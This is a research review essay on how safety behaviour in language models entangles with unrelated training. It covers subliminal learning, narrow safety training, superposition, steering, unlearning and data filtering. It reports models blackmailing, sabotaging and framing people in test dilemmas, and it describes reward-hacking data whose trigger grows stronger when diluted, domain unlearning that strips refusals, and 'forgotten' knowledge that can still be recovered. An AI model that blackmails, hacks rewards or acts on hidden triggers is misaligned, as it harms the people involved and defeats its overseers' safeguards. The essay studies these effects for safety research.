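The student may also pick up a trait the teacher didn't have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much training raised the student's probability of each possible trait. The increase could be larger for a different trait than for the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the larger effect.

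Subliminal learning is the clearest case of training that entangles concepts with unrelated meanings, since three-digit numbers have nothing to do with wolves. Nief and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Zur and colleagues (2025) that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely unavoidably makes certain unrelated ones more likely too. Superposition causes a similar overlap between directions. But most of these experiments concern favorite animals, and a preference between wolves and cats is probably easier to change by accident than a well-trained refusal.

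### Safety training that stays narrow

Anthropic's experience suggests that a few good examples are not enough to make a model safe. They should be enough if almost any training affected safety everywhere, because good behavior would then spread as readily as bad behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average, it misbehaved in 22% of runs.

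The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas that closely resembled the test, but misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The best version of this data reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and almost tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

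Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misaligned behavior in separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such data. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two released models differ in many other ways.

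In a different dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice that fitted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best in the audits. Training the model to advise others thus changed how it acted itself, even though the training conversations involved no tools and the tests required the model to use them.

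The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, misbehavior was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, even though they didn't involve situations like those in the tests. In another set of experiments, these stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

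In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, makes the more general judgment that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This counts against any simple version of the idea that a model has one character that training adjusts as a whole.

Other results from 2026 are more positive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer audits. However, generalizing from one deception test to another is a smaller step than generalizing from advice to conduct. Researchers may also be able to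 improve generalization in advance. According to Anthropic, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) found that teaching a model the content of its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, helps it generalize better from later alignment training.

### What predicts which changes spread

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on training and test prompts in similar ways, with moderate to high overlap. They tried several learning schedules but found no strong example of training that fit the narrow data equally well with less damage elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, but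 they also studied steering training away from broad misalignment by penalizing changes to the model's other outputs.

The effect of training examples on safety depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more often than before this training. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% on prompts that included the grading-script instruction.

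They explain this with a simple regression. Let the strength of the bad behavior be

y = a·(task) + b·(trigger)

where each bracket is 1 if that element is present and 0 if not, and the trigger here is the instruction. In the bad examples, task and trigger always appear together, so the data require only that a + b = 1. Training tends to attribute the behavior to the task (a large, b small), and the behavior then doesn't appear when the model meets the trigger on other tasks. Clean examples have the task without the trigger and show no bad behavior, which forces a = 0 and therefore b = 1. The trigger alone now produces the behavior. The researchers showed this only in small models with datasets they had constructed, but it means that a developer can't judge the risk of some training data by examining it separately from the rest.

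The character view predicts the direction of the larger effects better than the other two views. Training on wrong advice makes a model malicious, training on correct advice about the same topics doesn't, and training on good advice can undo the damage. The character view also offers a reason why Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset had so little effect. An assistant that ignores an opportunity for blackmail might be principled or just not have considered it, so the example reveals little about its character. A careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong reveals much more. The result of skipping the rewriting step supports this reading. But if the first dataset had worked, proponents could have explained that too, by saying that an assistant that never blackmails anyone must be good.

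The character view fails on details unrelated to character. It doesn't explain why the length of answers determines how quickly a model recovers, or why a love of wolves passes through numbers at rank 32 but not at rank 2. These results are consistent with an explanation based on how training uses the available weights to fit the data. The view that safety is spread through the model is compatible with all of them, but it predicts only that something will change, and it doesn't easily explain the many cases in which safety training stayed narrow.

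The separable-mechanism view explains little about emergent misalignment, which occurred in a model with no refusal training to damage. It may still explain the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found. Ceasing to refuse is a different change from starting to recommend bank robbery, and harmless fine-tuning usually causes only the loss of refusals.

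## Whether better tools would pull the concepts apart

Suppose a vector for "brand identity" weakens refusal. The model may store brand identity and refusal in overlapping directions, so that any push on one also moves the other. Or the model may store them separately, but the vector contains more than brand identity. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers build a vector from a limited set of contrasting examples, so it also captures whatever else varies with the concept in those examples. Better tools could remove this additional content from the vector, but not an overlap in the model itself.

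### How a model could store more concepts than dimensions

The main reason to expect overlap in the model is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

h = W·x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If b is negative, small positive numbers become zero too. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

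An example with five directions spaced evenly around a circle, and b set to −0.31, shows why rarity matters. If only feature 1 is active, Wᵀ·h is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two, so only feature 1 remains after adding b and applying the ReLU. If features 1 and 3 are both active, Wᵀ·h is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them. The network then wrongly recovers feature 2 and misses features 1 and 3. Two or more features coincide in about one input in 1,000 when each is active 1% of the time, but in 81% of inputs when each is active 50% of the time. Most concepts are rare in text, so a language model could store many of them this way and seldom make such errors.

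Steering can cause these errors even when only one concept is active. If an experimenter raises feature 1 to three times its normal strength, the readout for each of its two neighbors is 0.93, or 0.62 after subtracting 0.31, and the network treats both neighbors as present. Superposition therefore predicts that strong steering will have side effects that ordinary text would rarely produce.

Real models have far more room than this. Among N random directions in d dimensions, fewer than one pair on average will overlap by more than ε as long as

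N < e^(d·ε²/4)

With d = 4,096, that allows about 28,000 directions with a limit of 0.1 and about 10 billion with a limit of 0.15.

The small overlaps still add up. Elhage and colleagues measured this by summing the squares of a direction's overlaps with all the others. A total of 1 or more means that some combination of other features can activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. For 28,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the total averages 6.8, even though almost no pair overlaps by more than 0.1. Only a small share of the features are active in an ordinary sentence, so most of this interference doesn't occur. But a steering vector 75 units long would shift the reading by 7.5 units on a direction that overlaps with it by 0.1, and typically by about 1 unit on each of the thousands of others.

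These numbers show only that superposition could cause entanglement. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks to real ones.

### Overlap between features in real models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for this kind of interference in two small language models. They paired SAE features whose labels had unrelated meanings but whose directions overlapped, then steered with one feature of each pair. As superposition predicts, the models' next-word predictions shifted toward the other feature, and they shifted more when the overlap was larger.

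Gong and colleagues also found that the pairs which interfered in both small models affected larger models from other families. This fits less well with the idea that models pack unrelated concepts together only because there is room, since different models should then pack them differently. The members of a recurring pair may instead be related in a way their labels leave out, although the researchers could find a relation in only a minority of cases.

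*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a push along one feature spreads to neighboring directions. The study measured the smallest push along each refusal feature that raised refusals by 10 percentage points. More crowded features, meaning those with a higher average cosine similarity to their 50 nearest neighbors, tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and push size was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

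The researchers suggest that pushing along one feature also moves its neighbors, which helps when the neighbors promote refusal too. But they chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, so many of the neighbors may well concern refusal. The study shows that pushing along a feature has a stronger effect when the feature is crowded, which would be useful if the neighbors are related to refusal but dangerous if they aren't. It didn't measure side effects on other behaviors.

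Both studies use directions found by SAEs, so neither can settle whether the overlap is in the model or only in the SAE's features. An SAE may, for example, split one concept into several nearly identical features, which would make that part of the space look crowded. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs missed most of the true features in artificial data, so they may be unreliable for judging which concepts overlap.

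### What a single neuron adds

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model. Each layer's feed-forward output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)·wᵢ

Here aᵢ is how active neuron i is on this input, and wᵢ is that neuron's fixed vector. In effect, the model has hundreds of thousands of built-in steering vectors, which turn on and off depending on context.

Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated inputs. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this could happen without superposition, though many had taken it as a sign of superposition. For example, the model could store its concepts at right angles to each other, but in directions that don't line up with the neurons. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs is therefore weak evidence that the concepts overlap.

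Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. To read a neuron's vector, they used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the calculation nudges the activation at a layer ℓ, records how the final layer's activation moves, and averages the response over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J_ℓ. If U is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token, the neuron's vector w has the reading

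scores = U·J_ℓ·w

The highest-scoring tokens suggest which concept the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

In their main example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates and adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks like a mixture of hacking and religion, and an automated description of when it activates didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

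If this is right, much of the apparent mixing came from looking at only half of what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Safety could likewise be spread over many neurons without being mixed with unrelated concepts such as Portugal.

The 1% figure is limited as evidence about entanglement in two ways. First, the J-lens finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a small part of what the model processes. It might miss an effect of a neuron's vector that corresponds to no particular word, such as a slight push toward refusing. Second, the model can use a neuron's single output for unrelated purposes. The "John" neuron counts as clean because it adds one thing, yet an engineer who weakened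 it to make the model worse at naming hacking tools could also make it worse at naming evangelists.

### Whether most neurons have one job

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a much broader claim. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped to find some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can do different things.)

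These figures depend on judgment, because Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one job changes with how many weak activations the audit includes and with what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs began with one core concept and spread to related ones. One first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters, so someone who saw only the last stage would have trouble guessing the connection.

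His best evidence against superposition comes from an image model, InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had seemed interpretable. After he retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks, which have less room, should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for particular kinds. This is a real test of superposition, and the result counts against it. But image classifiers have to learn far fewer concepts than language models, so they may never run short of room.

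*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) also reports that SAEs mostly find copies of neurons the model already has. That would make SAE features less arbitrary than *Sanity Checks* suggests, though also less useful.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, provides more systematic evidence for language models from a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than any other. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage, compared with random text. The paper also reports that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, independently found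 that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do.

Whether this holds more widely is disputed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active group untouched. When that group is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 8%.

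The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 1% of those 286,000 neuron contributions mixed unrelated concepts, the upper end of Shone and Dunlap's estimate for other models, almost 3,000 per token would be mixed. Even a tiny share of mixed neurons could therefore cause many side effects. inneratom-ai has announced a study of the 90% claim, which is based on Cammarata's audits.

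*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable a model looks also depends on the text researchers study it with. Safety researchers worry most about unfamiliar inputs such as jailbreaks. A neuron that serves one function in ordinary text could serve another in these inputs, and an average over ordinary text would barely reflect the second function.

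### Clean neurons in a crowded space

Directions could overlap in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, even if the neurons are clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

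Some counting supports the second reason. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, and all of them write to activations with only 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of their vectors can be at right angles to each other. Whatever the arrangement, the average neuron's total on Elhage and colleagues' measure of overlap must be at least

442,368/4,096 − 1 = 107

This means that a neuron with a single function can't have a direction to itself. It doesn't prove that unrelated concepts overlap, since many neurons may write the same or similar things.

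Steering acts on this crowded space, so even a tool more precise than an ordinary steering vector can have off-target effects. For example, the neurons that Feng and colleagues held constant in QwQ-32B had output vectors that partly aligned with the refusal direction.

If the neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, engineers should be able to avoid more of these effects by choosing neurons for both what activates them and what they add, and by keeping their activations within the normal range. Shone and Dunlap found in their companion piece that neurons chosen this way steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. This is useful because it requires no training, but it doesn't show that the neurons cause fewer side effects. A fair comparison would match the methods for their effect on the target and then count changes in refusal and honesty.

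Pushing a single neuron outside its normal range can change the model drastically. In the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, by 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of an activation, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. One neuron made it say it was a smallpox virus. The 4% is rough because another language model labelled the replies and no person checked them. Random vectors of the same size might also produce strange identities. Still, the results show that pushing a unit too hard can disrupt the model even when the unit has been isolated.

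### One vector for four tasks

Everything so far assumes that a vector's effect depends on which concepts it overlaps with. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains that, in the ideal form of the linear hypothesis, concepts that don't logically interfere can have perpendicular directions, so steering along one shouldn't disturb the others.

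Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested two parts of this idea. One is that a longer vector means more of the same concept. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector v together with four strengths, so that

h′ = h + αᵢ·v

steered the model toward task i and not toward the other three. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. The training made suitable answers more likely while a KL penalty limited other changes. It worked: the same direction produced four different behaviors, depending only on how much of it Hewitt added.

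The other part is that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

Neither result is mysterious, because the layers after the steered one are nonlinear. Let a be the amount of v in an activation. Three simple neurons can compute

f(a) = ReLU(a − 1) − 2·ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

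This is 0 when a is 1 or less, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is 0 again when a is 3 or more. A layer with several such groups, each set to a different range of a, could respond to one vector in several unrelated ways. When the input is the sum of two vectors, in amounts a and b, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) stays off if one amount is 1 and the other is 0, but switches on if both are 1.

Finding a clean direction is therefore not enough to rule out entanglement. A vector could be at right angles to the refusal direction and have no effect on refusal at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, yet weaken refusal at 0.75. The toy calculation of refusal overlap would miss this because it assumes that the shift grows in proportion to strength.

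Hewitt searched for these vectors, so they may be unusual cases that no ordinary method would find. He replies that nobody has given a good reason to call SAE features or differences of averages more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, with less damage to quality and less interference between concepts. Hewitt invites critics to define naturalness precisely and show that their definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really behave linearly.

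His reply is a good answer to the claim that trained vectors are illegitimate, but not to the question of how often such effects occur. A vector in a few thousand dimensions has thousands of adjustable numbers, and gradient descent can use them to satisfy four conditions at once. We can therefore infer little about a vector built to shorten answers from the existence of a four-task vector. The point about crosstalk also gives some reason to hope that better tools would help, because if trained vectors cause less of it, part of the entanglement seen with averaged vectors came from the averaging.

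Ordinary vectors do sometimes behave nonlinearly, though. An anger vector increased blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only at moderate strengths, and some trait vectors weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safety whether they were added or subtracted. Hewitt also cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it difficult to steer toward several concepts at once. But Li and colleagues found that reversing a trait vector roughly reversed its effect on refusal, as linearity predicts. Linearity seems to be a fair approximation for some vectors over some range of strengths, but no one can yet tell from a vector alone where that range ends.

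Hewitt advises expecting complex responses to any intervention and relying on strong evaluations. This requires a lot of testing, because the results for one vector at one strength may not hold at another strength or in combination with other vectors. A developer with ten steering vectors, each usable at four strengths, has 40 individual settings to test, plus another 720 if the product can apply any two vectors together.

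## What entanglement means for removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with bioweapons or cyberattacks can try to remove its knowledge of those subjects, which is called unlearning. This depends on being able to remove one body of knowledge without changing anything else, including the model's safety behavior. If the dangerous knowledge is entangled with useful knowledge or with refusal, removing it will damage those too.

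### Forget sets and retain sets

Most unlearning methods start from two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as articles on virology, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep, often general text. Training then minimizes a combination of two losses:

L = L_forget + λ·L_retain

In the simplest version, the retain loss is the ordinary training loss and the forget loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed:

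L_retain = −(average of log p(text) over the retain set)

L_forget = average of log p(text) over the forget set

Lowering the total makes the forget set less likely and keeps the retain set likely, and λ sets the balance between the two. Since log p has no lower limit, the forget loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, and training may ruin the model. Later methods try to prevent this. A common one, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a random vector and keeps those for retain-set text close to their original values.

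Neither loss measures knowledge directly. A low forget loss means the model no longer produces or processes certain texts as it used to, which could happen without it losing any facts. A low retain loss doesn't show whether the model's behavior has changed in areas the retain set doesn't cover.

### Removing refusals in one domain

Unlearning can target a behavior as well as knowledge. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used it to remove refusals in a single domain because a medical chatbot, for example, may need to answer questions that a general assistant should refuse. The forget set was the model's own refusals in that domain, and at first there was no retain set. The researchers used Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and targeted either cybersecurity or "safety", a broad category of harmful requests taken from several public collections.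 The table shows how often Mistral refused prompts in seven domains. The last column is for the safety experiment with a retain set added.

| Domain | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
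| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals also reduced safety refusals by 30 points, the only large side effect. Removing safety refusals affected refusals in almost every category, and cybersecurity refusals fell by 57 points, as much as safety refusals themselves. The same pattern appeared in Qwen, where refusals fell from 93% to 13% for cybersecurity, from 100% to 62% for bias and from 100% to 71% for toxicity. Both models stayed within about a point of their original MMLU accuracy, partly because the researchers chose checkpoints that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects.

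Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. A model that answers questions it used to refuse hasn't necessarily become malicious in the way that models trained on insecure code did. The results look more like damage to a refusal mechanism that the domains share. In Qwen, safety unlearning also cut refusals of harmless prompts from 51.5% to 10.5%, as one would expect if refusal in general had weakened. The drop in Mistral was much smaller, from 42% to 34.5%.

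The choice of target also matters. "Safety" is a broad domain, and many of its requests probably resemble requests in the other six. In REPIT, Siu, Henry and colleagues mostly confined the loss of refusals to one topic, so spillover on the scale seen in Mistral is not inevitable.

The researchers also asked whether overlap in the original model could have predicted the spread. They built a concept vector for each target from 200 prompts, using the main direction along which layer 5 activations varied, and computed its cosine similarity with the activations for prompts from the other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped broadly with every other domain. This matches the overall pattern of lost refusals, but it is a correlation based on two interventions and doesn't predict the details well. For example, toxicity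 also overlapped with safety, yet toxicity refusals in Mistral fell by only 3.5 points.

To limit the damage, they added a retain set of refusals from the other domains and ordinary harmless instructions. They conclude that this "largely, if not fully" restores the lost refusals. That is true for cybersecurity in Mistral, but the model's bias refusals regained only 17 of the 57 points they had lost. In Qwen, cybersecurity regained 42 of 80 points, bias regained 8 of 38, and privacy didn't recover at all. The retain set worked better with the researchers' comparison method, which fine-tuned the models on answers that complied, and Mistral's bias refusals returned to 96%. Refusals in other domains could therefore sometimes be preserved, but including a domain in the retain set didn't guarantee this.

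### Knowledge that is hidden and not removed

Removing knowledge raises a further problem, because a model that fails a test may still contain the knowledge needed to pass it. Shone and Dunlap examined this in public models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

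凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. The cybersecurity part has 1,987 questions, and the model usually answers by picking a letter from A to D. Some unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

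This test has its own weakness, since a model can sometimes pick the right option from its wording without knowing the fact. But experiments on the models' internal workings also suggested that the answers were hidden, in one of two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation whenever it appears. Others seem to work out the answer and then suppress it shortly before the output. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test were of the trigger type. A forget loss like RMU's could easily lead to this result, because a model can satisfy it just by scrambling its activations for dangerous text.

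Other studies have reached similar conclusions without examining the model's internals. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, who retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Microsoft Research reports that models can appear to have forgotten information on standard tests but still reveal it in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) says that study recovered the information in up to 84.3% of tests, though typical rates may have been much lower.

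Hiding knowledge has some value, because it stops casual users from getting the answers. But it makes a good unlearning result weaker evidence about entanglement. Suppose a model drops to 25% on the cybersecurity questions and keeps its score on everything else. If the hacking knowledge is still there, this doesn't show that it is separate from the model's other knowledge, because the experiment hasn't tested whether the rest of the model can do without it.

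Actual removal seems to be harder and to have its own side effects. 凤凰网 also reports on the companion study of single neurons, in which the researchers tried to remove 18 individual facts and had to change between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of them. When they disrupted the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author, instead of saying that it no longer knew. Removing a fact can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, which would count against the model on a test of honesty. Orgad and colleagues' method couldn't isolate factual knowledge either.

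### Leaving the material out of training

If knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, developers can instead prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their pipeline first searched documents for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It then ran a classifier on documents with at least two of these terms to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

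The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 5.0%. They replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had approved, so that the models still trained on a similar amount of science.

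Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target topics, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The reduction lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, because filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to read and apply them.

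This is good evidence that a model can do without one area of knowledge, but weaker evidence about safety behavior, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't give their models formal instruction training and mostly tested them on single questions. Tests on a model that never learned to refuse can't show whether filtering makes refusals less reliable.

A model might need to know something about a danger to recognize a request for it, so removing that knowledge could make such requests harder to recognize. Earlier work on toxic language found that models that saw less toxic text in training were less toxic but harder to teach to handle toxic queries well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested whether filtering training data to remove dangerous abilities causes the same problem. It filters single tokens, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removes whole documents. The filtered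 models generalized from refusal training better than an unfiltered model did. They were also ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Dangerous knowledge may differ from toxic language because recognizing a dangerous request takes far less knowledge than fulfilling it. A model can learn to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious without knowing how to do it, whereas someone who can recognize an insult usually knows enough to write one. If this explanation is right, filtering should be safest for topics that require a lot of specialist knowledge.

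### Confining a topic to chosen parameters

Filtering depends on finding the right documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering this strictly throws away useful science, but loosening the filter would let more dangerous material through.

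Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model train on everything but control where it stores one topic. They reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the topic, and call these parameters θ_forget and the rest θ_retain. Each training example then falls into one of three groups:

- On text that clearly belongs to the topic, training updates only θ_forget.
- On text that clearly doesn't belong to it, the model runs with θ_forget set to zero, so training updates only θ_retain and the model learns to work without the reserved part.
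- On text with an uncertain label, training updates both.

After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. The method is named selective gradient masking (SGTM) for the blocked updates in the first group.

When researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved parameters, even though nothing forced it to. Presumably the model already relied mostly on these parameters for Spanish, so they received most of the corrections. This matters for biology text with an uncertain label, which could otherwise teach biology to the rest of the model. SGTM kept working when many Spanish examples had no label, whereas filtering failed quickly. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as the researchers increased its size from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about models thousands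 of times larger.

In the most realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared SGTM with two filters and RMU. To check how durable the removal was, they measured how much more biology text each model had to train on to match a model that had never lost biology.

| Method | What it removes | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|
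| RMU | Biology, after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | Biology articles | 85 million |
| Strict filter | Articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | 92 million |
| SGTM | Parameters reserved for biology | 92 million |

SGTM was as durable as the strict filter without discarding three neighboring fields. For any given level of general knowledge, or of knowledge in the neighboring fields alone, it also left the model with less biology than either filter did. However, it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge, and on the Spanish task it lost slightly more English than filtering did. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the measurements cover only knowledge, so they don't show whether refusal or honesty would survive the removal.

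*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming. A developer could train one model, then provide a version with the virology module to a vetted laboratory and a version without it to the public. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with AE Studio, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

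Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace, but the models they searched hadn't been trained with methods like these to keep anything separate. SGTM shows that training can create a separation that wouldn't otherwise arise, though it can't separate what two topics have in common. Much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also useful for making biological weapons, so a developer has to decide whether to remove it. Removing it makes the model less useful for vaccine work, and keeping it leaves in knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

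### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered out hacking data before releasing the weights of its large model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said that it had reduced the model's hacking skills, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI will make hacking easier. The company could not rely on monitoring users, because anyone would be able to download the weights and run the model.

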